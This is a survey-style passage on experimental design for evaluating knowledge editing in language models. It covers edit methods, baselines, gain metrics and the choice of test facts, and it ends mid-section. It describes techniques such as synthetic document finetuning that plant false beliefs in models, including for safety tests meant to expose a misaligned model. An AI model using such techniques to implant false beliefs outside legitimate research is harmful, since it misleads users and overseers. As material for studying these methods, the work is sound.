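# Experimental controls and evaluation design in studies of language-model knowledge editing

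## What would show that an edit changed a model's belief?

Knowledge editing methods change what a language model states as fact without retraining it from scratch. Developers want these methods because facts go out of date and models pick up errors. Safety researchers also sometimes want a model to hold a particular false belief, such as a wrong account of a hazardous procedure, or a belief about its own situation that would lead a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment. In each case, somebody makes an edit, asks the model about the edited fact, gets the new answer and concludes that the model now believes it. That conclusion may be wrong, because many things other than a changed belief could produce the same answer.

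### How a model states a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". This fact shows up only in the probabilities that the network's weights produce (GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues mostly edited, has 1.5 billion weights), and the network contains no list of facts that an editor could correct.

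A researcher can find out which answer a model favours in two simple ways, by reading the answer it generates or by comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers. These methods can disagree. If a model gives "English" a probability of 2%, "French" 1%, and some third word 30%, the comparison favours "English", but the model will probably not generate "English".

The running example comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false claims that Meng and colleagues compiled for testing edits. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the record, which concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and the edit changes the answer from "French", which is true, to "English". Editing papers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so the edit replaces (Darrieux, mother tongue, French)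 with (Darrieux, mother tongue, English).

### Six ways to make the edit

With a locate-then-edit method, the researcher first finds the weights that matter most for a fact and then changes only those. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, then restored the network's internal states one at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. Among the early states, those with the largest effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Their editor, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* in that region as a store of keys and values. It takes a key *k\** that represents "Darrieux", computes a value *v\** that would make the model output "English", and changes *W* so that *Wk\** = *v\** while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT and AlphaEdit later built on the same idea.

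Plain fine-tuning trains the model further on the new statement, adjusting the weights until "English" becomes probable. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) notes that this often damages unrelated knowledge. Meng and colleagues also tried a constrained version that keeps each weight within a small distance of its old value.

A trained editor network is a second network used only to compute changes to the language model's weights. Researchers train it to convert the weight change that fine-tuning would make into one that does less harm. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) names MEND and MALMEN as examples. Meng and colleagues report that such networks take about a tenth of a second per edit, after hours or days of training.

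Editing methods that add memory usually leave the model's original weights unchanged. According to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), SERAC stores each edit separately and uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. The result then depends heavily on this lookup, and *ManiEdit* (2026) lists reworded questions as one of the approach's weaknesses.

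Prompting is simpler still. The researcher puts the claim in the text before the question, and the edit disappears when that text is removed. A method called IKE also adds worked examples. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) prints an IKE prompt for Darrieux in which the examples pair invented facts about other people with completions. Some completions follow the invented fact, and others are about a different person whom the fact should not affect.

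Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many documents that treat the inserted claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic and collaborators, the researchers start from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model draws key facts from it, lists kinds of document that might mention them, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary training text, using 40,000 in their main experiments. For Darrieux, the documents might include obituaries, film reviews and interviews that all take her English-speaking childhood for granted.

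### Edit success, generalization and specificity

After the edit, most studies report three scores.

Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the inserted answer to the prompt used for editing. For example, an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English succeeds if the model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

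Generalization is the share of reworded questions on which the edited model gives the inserted answer. CounterFact supplies two rewordings per record, which often begin with an unrelated sentence. One of the two for Darrieux is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native".

Specificity, or locality, is the extent to which an edit leaves answers outside its scope unchanged. CounterFact tests it on neighbours, which are other subjects for whom the old answer is true. If an edit changes a person's language from French, for example, the model should still say that Léon Blum, Montesquieu and Maurice Genevoix spoke French.

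A method can do superbly on two of these and still be useless, as some of the results that Meng and colleagues obtained on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL show:

| Model | Edit success (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
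| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

MEND looks perfect in every column except the last. After a typical edit, the model also favours the inserted answer for nearly every neighbour, so it treats Blum and Montesquieu as English speakers along with Darrieux. It would be odd to say that such a model has learned something about Darrieux.

Studies use the same names for these scores but compute them differently. On CounterFact, an edit from "French" to "English" succeeds if the model gives "English" the higher probability, even if it would say neither. On zsRE, an older set of questions and answers, Meng and colleagues instead required the inserted answer to be the most probable one. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines specificity as keeping the original predictions on unrelated questions. By that definition, an unedited model should score 100. In one of the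 paper's tests it scores 38.21, and an editor called RLEdit raises the score to 49.19, so the score must measure how many unrelated answers are correct rather than how many stayed the same. Without the unedited model's score for comparison, a reader could mistake RLEdit's improvement for serious damage.

### Four question formats

The standard scores suit claims that fit in one short sentence. Wang and colleagues inserted longer stories, such as a false account of how to bake a cake, and wrote four kinds of test for them. Each test starts from two descriptions of the world, one with the false claim and one with the true claim. The last column below shows the formats adapted to the Darrieux example.

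| Format | What the model gets | What counts as belief in the inserted claim | A version for Darrieux |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A factual question with four options; the true answer may be missing | Choosing the option that fits the inserted claim | Which language did Darrieux speak first: English, Dutch, Russian or Italian? |
| MCQ Distinguish | A multiple-choice question that offers both the true and the false claim | Choosing the false one | Was her mother tongue French or English? |
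| Open-Ended Belief | An open question on the subject | A second language model judges that the reply fits the false claim better than the true one | Describe Darrieux's childhood and schooling. |
| Generative Distinguish | Both descriptions of the world, with a request to reason about which is more likely to be true | Settling on the false one | Here are two accounts of her life. Which is right? |

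The formats differ in whether they alert the model that the claim may be fake and whether they let it reason in writing before it answers. Both differences matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square). The model used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked out the true account when shown both side by side. Scores on Generative Distinguish, which Wang and colleagues regard as the most stringent of the four formats, fell steadily as the inserted claims became less plausible.

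Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish, each used alone, would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the gravity edit succeeded. Resolving the disagreement requires some account of what a belief is supposed to do, not just a preference for one format.

### Belief as consistent behaviour

The discussion below uses Wang and colleagues' working definition, on which a model believes a fact if it is "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar position in philosophy, dispositionalism, on which believing something means having the right dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, similarly attributes a belief to a model only when its answers stay consistent across related questions.

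Under this definition, a model's output of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is weak evidence of belief, because it is one piece of behaviour in one context. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an edited model generated the inserted answer, "DC Universe", when answering freely, but selected its old answer, "New Gods", when given both as options. The definition also makes belief a matter of degree, since a model may behave consistently with a claim in most contexts but not in others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure this degree in *Believe It or Not* and call it belief depth.

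Not everyone accepts that language models have beliefs to edit, and Wang and colleagues themselves note that the matter is uncertain. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues would like to hold edited models to the standard of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) they describe two ways in which models might lack beliefs of their own. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may be a simulator of authors, in which case beliefs belong only to whichever author it is imitating at the moment, and it is unclear whose belief about Darrieux the edit has changed. Or a model may be more like a database, which stores text with no tendency to keep it consistent. Against both possibilities, Hase and colleagues point out that chat models are trained further with rewards for truthful and consistent answers, which pushes them some way towards having a view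 of their own, though nobody knows how far. When an edit fails to carry over to related questions, the cause may therefore be the editing method, a model that could not keep its beliefs consistent anyway, or a model that was only ever imitating its training text.

More recent evidence makes the assumption more plausible, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether "belief" helps an observer predict what a model will do. They used 500 cases in each of three subjects (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and asked each model for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions, and bets at stated odds. They inferred the model's supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the outputs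 and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a measure of how often they ranked outcomes correctly, where 0.5 is chance. The predictions were much worse for less capable models.

Smolin and Wilder asked about uncertain situations described in the prompt, whereas an edit is meant to change a fact stored from training, such as Darrieux's mother tongue. The gap between strong and weak models should still worry researchers who edit models, because much of the editing literature uses small models such as GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. If a model of that size answers inconsistently after an edit, it may also answer inconsistently about facts that nobody edited.

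### The effect of an edit

A score after editing is not yet a result. What the researcher wants is the effect of the edit: the edited model's behaviour minus what the same model would have done without that edit. If *S* is the score on a fixed set of questions, then

effect = *S*(edited model) − *S*(same model without the edit),

with the same wording, settings and scoring rule on both sides. Medical researchers can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Editors are luckier, since they can keep a copy of the model from before the edit and put the same questions to it.

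In the CounterFact results above, ROME's edit success is 100.0, but the effect of the edit is 77.8 points, because GPT-2 XL already rated the false answer above the true one in 22.2% of cases. ROME's specificity of 75.4 is only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. Subtracting the unedited model's score can therefore make a result look better or worse. Gu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without teacher forcing, a scoring method in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's edit success fell from 96.16 to 78.00, but the unedited model's score fell further, from 45.74 to 18.10, so the effect of the edit rose from about 50 points to about 60.

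A large edit needs a carefully chosen baseline. Synthetic document finetuning does at least two things: it presents the claim, and it trains the model further on tens of thousands of documents. Comparing the edited model with the original measures the combined effect of both. To isolate the effect of the claim, the researcher needs a control condition, a version of the experiment that differs from the edit only in the claim.

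### Six other explanations of a high score

Suppose an edited model now answers "English" and the study reports a high score. Any of the following could explain the result even if the model's belief did not change.

- It already knew, or at least already leaned that way. When Wang and colleagues inserted false versions of events from after the model's training data ended, the unedited model sometimes chose the false version too, probably because they had picked surprising events and the false version sounded likelier.
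- It guessed. Four options give a blind guesser 25%, and the unedited models of Wang and colleagues beat that on MCQ Knowledge, because the wording of a question sometimes gave the inserted answer away.
- The scoring helped. Teacher forcing is one example; counting "English" as a success because it narrowly beats "French" is another.
- Training in general moved it. Any heavy dose of further training can make a model more agreeable, more erratic or fonder of certain words, whatever the documents say about Darrieux.
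- It learned a word association. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, gave edited models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and they still answered "English". That looks more like a link between a name and a word than knowledge about a person.
- It is playing along. A model whose prompt asserts that Darrieux grew up speaking English may go along with the premise as an actor would, and drop it when someone asks what it really thinks.

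Subtracting the unedited model's score corrects for prior leanings, and for guessing and generous scoring to the extent that they help both models equally. It does not correct for the general effects of training, which require a second model trained similarly but without the claim. Word association and playing along are harder to deal with because the edit causes them, so no comparison between a model with the edit and one without it will remove them. To distinguish them from belief, researchers need questions that a model with the belief would answer differently from a model that has only the association or is only playing along.

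## What did the model answer before the edit?

The easiest of these explanations to check is that the model already gave the inserted answer. Checking takes one extra run, in which the researcher asks the unedited model every test question.

### Facts the model already knew

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that commonly used datasets do not ensure that the model was wrong before the edit. An edit can correct a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, only if the model was making it. They tested Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the questions from three datasets before and after editing it. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, where the correct answer is the one the edit inserts.

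| Model | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama2-7B | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
| ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |
| MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| FT-L (constrained fine-tuning of one layer) | 56.30 | 53.82 | 66.70 |
| FT-M (fine-tuning of one layer on the answer words only) | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| LoRA (training a small add-on to frozen weights) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

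FT-L's raw score is highest on WikiBio and lowest on zsRE. Subtracting the pre-edit scores in the first row reverses that order. Editing raises the score by 16.33 points on zsRE, 8.90 on WikiData-recent and only 5.35 on WikiBio. A reader who saw only the raw score of 66.70 might think that two thirds of the edits had worked.

A researcher can't borrow the baseline from another study either. Llama2-7B scored 37.49% on zsRE before editing, but the unedited models in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* scored between 2.5% and 3.8%. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.00% before editing and 43.00% after single edits with AlphaEdit. Editing raised its score by 40 points, but subtracting the Llama2-7B baseline instead would give a gain of less than 6. The studies used different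 models and probably prompted and scored them differently too.

Even with one model and one dataset, both runs need the same prompts and the same decoding settings, which are the rules for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. The most important setting is temperature: at 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it picks tokens at random, favouring the probable ones, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Small changes to a prompt can also affect the answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and found that as few as ten tokens changed how often GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered particular questions correctly. If researchers rewrite the prompt between the two runs, some of the difference in scores may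 come from the rewriting.

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, so that every edit would start from a known error. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those whose question has several right answers (Canada, for example, has diplomatic relations with many countries). They turned the remaining triples into questions, put them to each model at temperature 0, and kept the ones it got wrong. Llama3-8B, for instance, answered that the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago is "Pierreport Hill", but the correct answer is El Cerro del Aripo. Models make different mistakes, so each one needs its own list. They found 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B, and sampled about 2,000 per model. QAEdit, another benchmark, also keeps only questions that the model had failed.

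The unedited model scores 0% on HalluEditBench by construction. FT-M, which was nearly perfect on the three older datasets, scored only about 60% on it with Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older datasets make editing methods look better than they are. That may well be so, but the models' prior knowledge of the answers cannot explain the drop. FT-M scored 100% on WikiData-recent, so it fixed every question that Llama2-7B had got wrong there, which was more than half of the set. If the only problem with the older datasets were that the model already knew many of the answers, FT-M should have scored 100% on HalluEditBench as well. So the new facts must be harder to insert, or the new test must be stricter in some other way.

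The 0% also holds only for the exact question used in the selection. When Huang and colleagues reworded the questions, turned them into multiple choice or asked for a yes or no, the unedited models got some of them right, so each type of question needs its own baseline. GRACE, a method that stores edits in a separate memory attached to one layer, had nearly the highest edit success of the seven methods tested, but its generalization scores were lower than those of the unedited model. A reader who assumed a baseline of zero would have credited GRACE with some generalization, even though the edits had made the model worse at the reworded questions.

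### One hundred questions, before and after

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about a different inserted claim. The unedited model gives the inserted answer on 40 of them and the edited model on 70. Comparing the answers question by question shows that both models give the inserted answer on 35 questions and only the edited model gives it on another 35. Only the unedited model gives it on 5, and neither does on the remaining 25.

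| | Edited model gives the inserted answer | Edited model gives another answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model gives the inserted answer | 35 (kept) | 5 (lost) | 40 |
| Unedited model gives another answer | 35 (new) | 25 (never) | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The raw gain is 70 − 40 = 30 points, which is also the 35 new answers minus the 5 lost ones.

Normalised gain divides the raw gain by the room there was for improvement. If *b* is the unedited model's score as a fraction and *e* is the edited model's, then

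normalised gain = (*e* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

Retention is the share of the original inserted answers that survive, here 35/40 = 0.875.

The normalised gain equals the share of open questions that the edit converted only when the edit causes no losses. Here the edit converted 35 of the 60 open questions, or 58%, but the 5 losses reduce the normalised gain to 50%.

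The totals alone cannot show how many answers the edit lost. Scores of 40 before and 70 after are compatible with anything from 10 to 40 kept answers:

| Kept | New | Lost | Never | Raw gain | Normalised gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the method works on half of the open questions and ruins none of the answers that were already as desired. In the last row, it works on every open question but ruins three quarters of the answers that were already as desired. A developer would want to know which of these methods they have, and only the question-by-question comparison shows this.

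Normalised gain comes from research on teaching. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake gives the example of a class whose score on a physics test rises from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19 out of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. Equal losses can give very different values. A fall from 90% to 80% gives a normalised gain of −1, while a fall from 10% to 0% gives −0.11. According to *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), a single student's normalised gain can range from 1 down to minus infinity, and is undefined if the student started with a perfect score. An editing study that reports normalised gain should also report *b* and *e*.

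Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They sorted 21,036 questions by whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them correctly always, sometimes or never across ten prompts, trained the model on some of the facts it never got right, and sorted all the questions again. After training on ten new facts, the model had learned all ten, so its edit success was perfect. But across the whole collection, questions moved to a better category at a rate of 0.021 and to a worse one at a rate of 0.245. Losses were larger than gains in almost all of their training set-ups.

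Some of the movement in any such table is noise. Suppose the edit did nothing, and the model has a 40% chance of giving the inserted answer to each of the 100 questions on each run. Two runs of this unchanged model would produce, on average, 16 kept answers, 24 new, 24 lost and 36 never. A researcher who took the second run for an edited model would report 40% retention and mistake the lost answers for damage from the edit. To find out how much movement to expect, a researcher can run the unedited model twice and make a four-cell table from the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this sort, on two samples of the same model.

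The study of made-up words shows that changes on individual questions can remain after this correction even when overall accuracy stays the same. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question without the nonsense prefix and 20 with it, and estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing two groups from the answers without the prefix. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, changed by 0.0 points. On the tenth of questions where accuracy dropped most, it fell by an average of 19.7 points more than noise would produce, but improvements on other questions offset the loss. An edit changes much more than a nonsense prefix does, so there is little reason to expect its losses to show in overall accuracy.

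### Gain and damage in one score

*IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026), a current benchmark, builds in several of these precautions. It tests whether one language model can edit another by reading and rewriting its weights directly, without the usual training procedure. The editors include recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the edited model is always Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. In one task, the editor must update the name of Intel's chief executive. Gemma answered "Pat Gelsinger" before the edit. During Astra's edits, its answer changed to "Lipman", then "Lip-Lip Ling", and finally "Lip-Bu Tan".

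When the editor has finished, the evaluators load the unedited and edited versions of Gemma in separate fresh processes, so that nothing except the weight change can carry over from the editing session. Both versions get the same questions, which the editor has not seen, with the same settings and greedy decoding. There are 30 editing tasks in ten families, with 551 target questions in total. The unedited model already passed 104 of these. The evaluators also use 2,288 control questions that the unedited model answered correctly, and count how many it still answers correctly afterwards. The score for each task is

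reward = max(0, (*e* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)) × *r*,

where *b* and *e* are the shares of target questions passed before and after the edit, and *r* is retention on the controls. An editor that makes the requested change by wrecking everything else gets little credit. Because *r* is computed on the controls, losing a target answer that was already right lowers the gain but leaves *r* unchanged.

Because the max(0, …) in the reward sets every negative gain to zero, an edit that makes the target behaviour worse earns the same reward as no edit. In the tasks on answer length, the unedited model passed 2 of 9 targets. It passed none after Astra's edits and 2 after those of another editor, GPT-6.1 Terra, but both editors scored 0.0000.

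Clipping can also give a positive score to an editor that does harm overall. GLM 5.3, an open model, reduced the target successes from 104 to 85 but still received a reward of 0.0135. It improved one task, made one worse and left 28 unchanged, and the average includes the improvement in full but counts the larger loss as zero. An editor whose changes were pure luck would also get a positive score. If it took one task from 50% to 70% and another from 50% to 30%, its average normalised gain would be 0, but its average clipped gain would be 0.2. Von Csefalvay and colleagues are aware of the problem, and report the signed changes and raw counts next to the reward.

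Education researchers also clip negative gains to zero. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) includes a formula that does this for any student who did worse after the course than before, and questions how much one learns from students who started high and ended low. That may be fair for students, since a lower mark may just reflect a bad day. But greedy decoding has no such random variation, so a lower score from an edited model means that the edit did damage.

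The total of 104 successes also needs to be broken down by family before anyone uses it as a baseline. Of those successes, 98 come from the family that tests whether the model keeps a right answer when the prompt suggests a wrong one. The unedited model passed 51% of the targets in that family but none of the 9 targets for factual updates, which are the part of the benchmark closest to ordinary knowledge editing. The pooled baseline of 19% is therefore far too low for resisting false suggestions and too high for factual updates.

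### Keeping only the questions the model got wrong

One way to control for prior knowledge is to ask the unedited model every question once and keep only the ones it gets wrong, but this doesn't produce a baseline of zero when answers are sampled.

Suppose the unedited model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. On the first run it gets about 30 right and 70 wrong, and the researcher keeps only the 70. Those questions are no harder for the model than the other 30, since chance alone determined which ones it got wrong. If the same unedited model is asked the 70 again, it will get about 21 of them right, or 30%. An edit that changed nothing would therefore appear to have corrected 30% of the model's errors, and an edit that raised the score to 65% would appear to have added 65 percentage points when it had added only 35.

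Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When someone selects cases for an extreme result that came partly from luck, the luck usually does not repeat, so the next result tends to fall closer to the average.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the problem smaller but harder to predict. If *p* is the chance that the unedited model gets a given question right, the expected score on a rerun of the kept questions is

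average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of (1 − *p*),

since a question must first fail, with probability 1 − *p*, and then succeed, with probability *p*. If half the questions have a *p* of 0 and the other half 0.6, the overall success rate is again 30%, but the kept questions score 17% on the rerun. A researcher who has run the model only once can't tell these two situations apart.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of very hard expert questions, compiled by testing candidate questions on leading models and rejecting those the models could answer. The models still scored above zero on the finished exam, which the paper attributes to "inherent noise in model inference". It warns against treating small rises near zero as progress.

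The same error can exaggerate damage if a study selects control facts because the model got them right once. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy to about 80% on facts from the category that the model knew best. The paper reports a drop of roughly 13 points from the baseline before fine-tuning, so the model started at about 93%. A fact normally enters this category only if the model gets it right under every prompt, so a reader might assume that the model started at 100% and wrongly attribute the other 7 points to fine-tuning. Some of those 7 points may come from a different test prompt rather than from luck when the facts were sorted.

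Greedy decoding removes chance variation when an identical question is repeated, because the model will give the same wrong answer again. The result can still depend on the chance choice of wording. A model may miss a fact under one phrasing and get it right under another, as the unedited models did on HalluEditBench's reworded questions. Greedy decoding also hides answers that the model can produce but doesn't rank first.

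### Sampling first, then rerunning

Repeated sampling deals with most of this. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a procedure called SliCK to sort facts by how well a model knows them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which gave 170 answers per fact. The table gives their four categories and the share of facts in each for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on the EntityQuestions dataset.

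| Category | Rule | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

A researcher who relied on greedy answers, even with all ten prompts, would have classed 53% of these facts as unknown to the model. For about a third of those, sampling produced the right answer. For example, the model's greedy answers about Scott McGrew's occupation included film director and actor, but its sampled answers included the correct one, journalist. An edit that makes "journalist" the model's first answer may only have raised the probability of an answer the model could already give.

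The categories seem to reflect a real difference. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on various sets of other facts, then tested it on questions the training had not covered. The resulting models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions right, compared with 6.5% to 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown ones.

However, the baseline may be above zero even after stricter screening. If every question has a 30% success rate, about 3 in 100 will fail ten times in a row by chance, and their success rate is still 30%. More samples help because most real collections contain many facts that the model doesn't know at all, and these make up a growing share of the questions that survive. To find out how well the screening worked, the researcher has to run the unedited model again on the kept questions and use the score from these new answers alone as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues likewise used one set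 of samples to rank questions by how badly they were affected and another to measure the change in the worst-affected ones.

Filtering is also optional. Huang and colleagues needed it because they wanted to know whether editing corrects errors, so they needed questions the unedited model got wrong. A researcher who only wants the average effect of an edit can keep every question and subtract the unedited model's success rate on each one from the edited model's. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these paired differences, together with repeated answers to each question, and advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison with one answer per problem, and 1 to 2 points after averaging over many answers. Any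 selection of questions must depend only on the unedited model's answers, because dropping questions based on what happened after the edit would bias the result, and rerunning the unedited model could not correct that bias.

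## Which facts make a fair test?

Before researchers can screen for facts the model already knew, they have to choose which facts to screen. Editing studies use four kinds of facts. In the table, "training cutoff" means the date a model's training text ends.

| Kind of fact | Example | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about a real subject | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English | The researcher knows the true answer and can see whether the new one displaces it | How likely the model already found the false answer, and what else would have to change with it |
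| Real event after the training cutoff | Whether a damaged plane landed safely | No training document should report the outcome | Which outcome the model would guess |
| Invented person or event | A novelist who does not exist | Nobody wrote about the subject before the study | Hints in names and wording, and whether the method can replace an old answer |
| Fact the model gets wrong | The highest point of Trinidad and Tobago | There is an error to correct | Whether the model has a mistaken view or no view |

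### False claims about real subjects

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make editing tests harder. They cite a 2021 finding that standard tests understated the difficulty of editing, because the inserted answers were often ones the model already rated as likely. Suppose a model gives the true answer, "French", a probability of 40% and the false answer, "English", 38%. A slight change puts "English" ahead, and the edit counts as a success. If the probabilities start at 60% and 0.1%, the same change leaves "French" ahead. Meng and colleagues therefore wanted false answers that started with low scores compared with the true ones.

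Each record began as a true triple from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts and hand-written sentence templates. A random answer to the same relation replaced the true one, so Darrieux was given another language rather than a city. One template became the prompt for the edit, and two others became the rewordings. The neighbours came from Wikidata.

A random draw makes most of the false answers unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is. CounterFact has only about 60 different answers per relation, and some of them, such as "English" for a mother tongue, are reasonable guesses for almost anyone. The paper's scores for unedited models show how often those models already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. These scores date from 2022 and shouldn't be used as a baseline for a current model.

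| Unedited model | Parameters | False answer ahead, edit prompt (%) | False answer ahead, rewordings (%) | True answer ahead, neighbours (%) | Average lead of the true answer, edit prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 25.0 | 27.4 | 74.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 23.9 | 27.4 | 75.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.2 |

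The true answers' average lead, in the last column, is surprisingly small at 4.8 points. It would have been tens of points if GPT-2 XL had given most of them high probability. Some of the missing probability may have gone to other ways of continuing the sentence, but many of these edits probably had little existing knowledge to override. A current model has probably learned more about the same subjects, so the same record may now test something different.

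A false claim about a real subject also leaves it unclear what else has to change. If Darrieux grew up speaking English, she may or may not still have grown up in France. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity that weakens with the cube of distance. The length of the Earth's year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Questions about the consequences have no right answer until the researcher decides what they are. Researchers can specify them in advance in the universe contexts used in synthetic document finetuning, but not in a bare triple.

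### Four classes of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four classes, using rules of thumb that roughly track how hard a claim is to insert.

| Class | Example of an inserted claim | How it relates to what the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it, and it often sounds plausible before the edit |
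| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event contradict it, but basic world knowledge does not |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | It sounds plausible until somebody who knows the subject looks closely |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | It conflicts with basic science or history |

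Another of the subtle claims, in Slocum and colleagues' summary of the work, is that children dream in black and white.

These classes are useful labels but rough measurements. The egregious class in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues contained both the claim that the results of sums depend on where one does them and the much more ordinary claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. An average over such a class depends a good deal on which claims the researchers picked. The classes also differ in topic, since the first two consist of news and the others are mostly technical. Slocum and colleagues found that edits to egregious claims produce shallower beliefs, but some of the difference could come from the topics.

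It is better to measure plausibility claim by claim. Slocum and colleagues tried two ways to do this with the unedited model. Its ratings of each claim, from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), predicted the results of the edit rather weakly. The probability it gave to the false option in a two-way choice predicted them much better, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most of their tests, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

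Part of that fit is expected, because a claim that starts at 70% probability can finish high even if the edit does very little. A stricter analysis would test whether the starting probability predicts the change in the score.

### Why unedited models sided with false news

Events after a model's training cutoff seem ideal, since no training document contradicts the inserted claim. Wang and colleagues wrote false versions of real news stories. One real story is about the Jeju Air plane that crashed at Muan airport in South Korea on 29 December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. In the false version, the plane lands safely despite trouble with its front landing gear. In another pair, President Trump announces the $500 billion Stargate project for AI infrastructure in the true story and a $5 billion project called Gateway in the false one.

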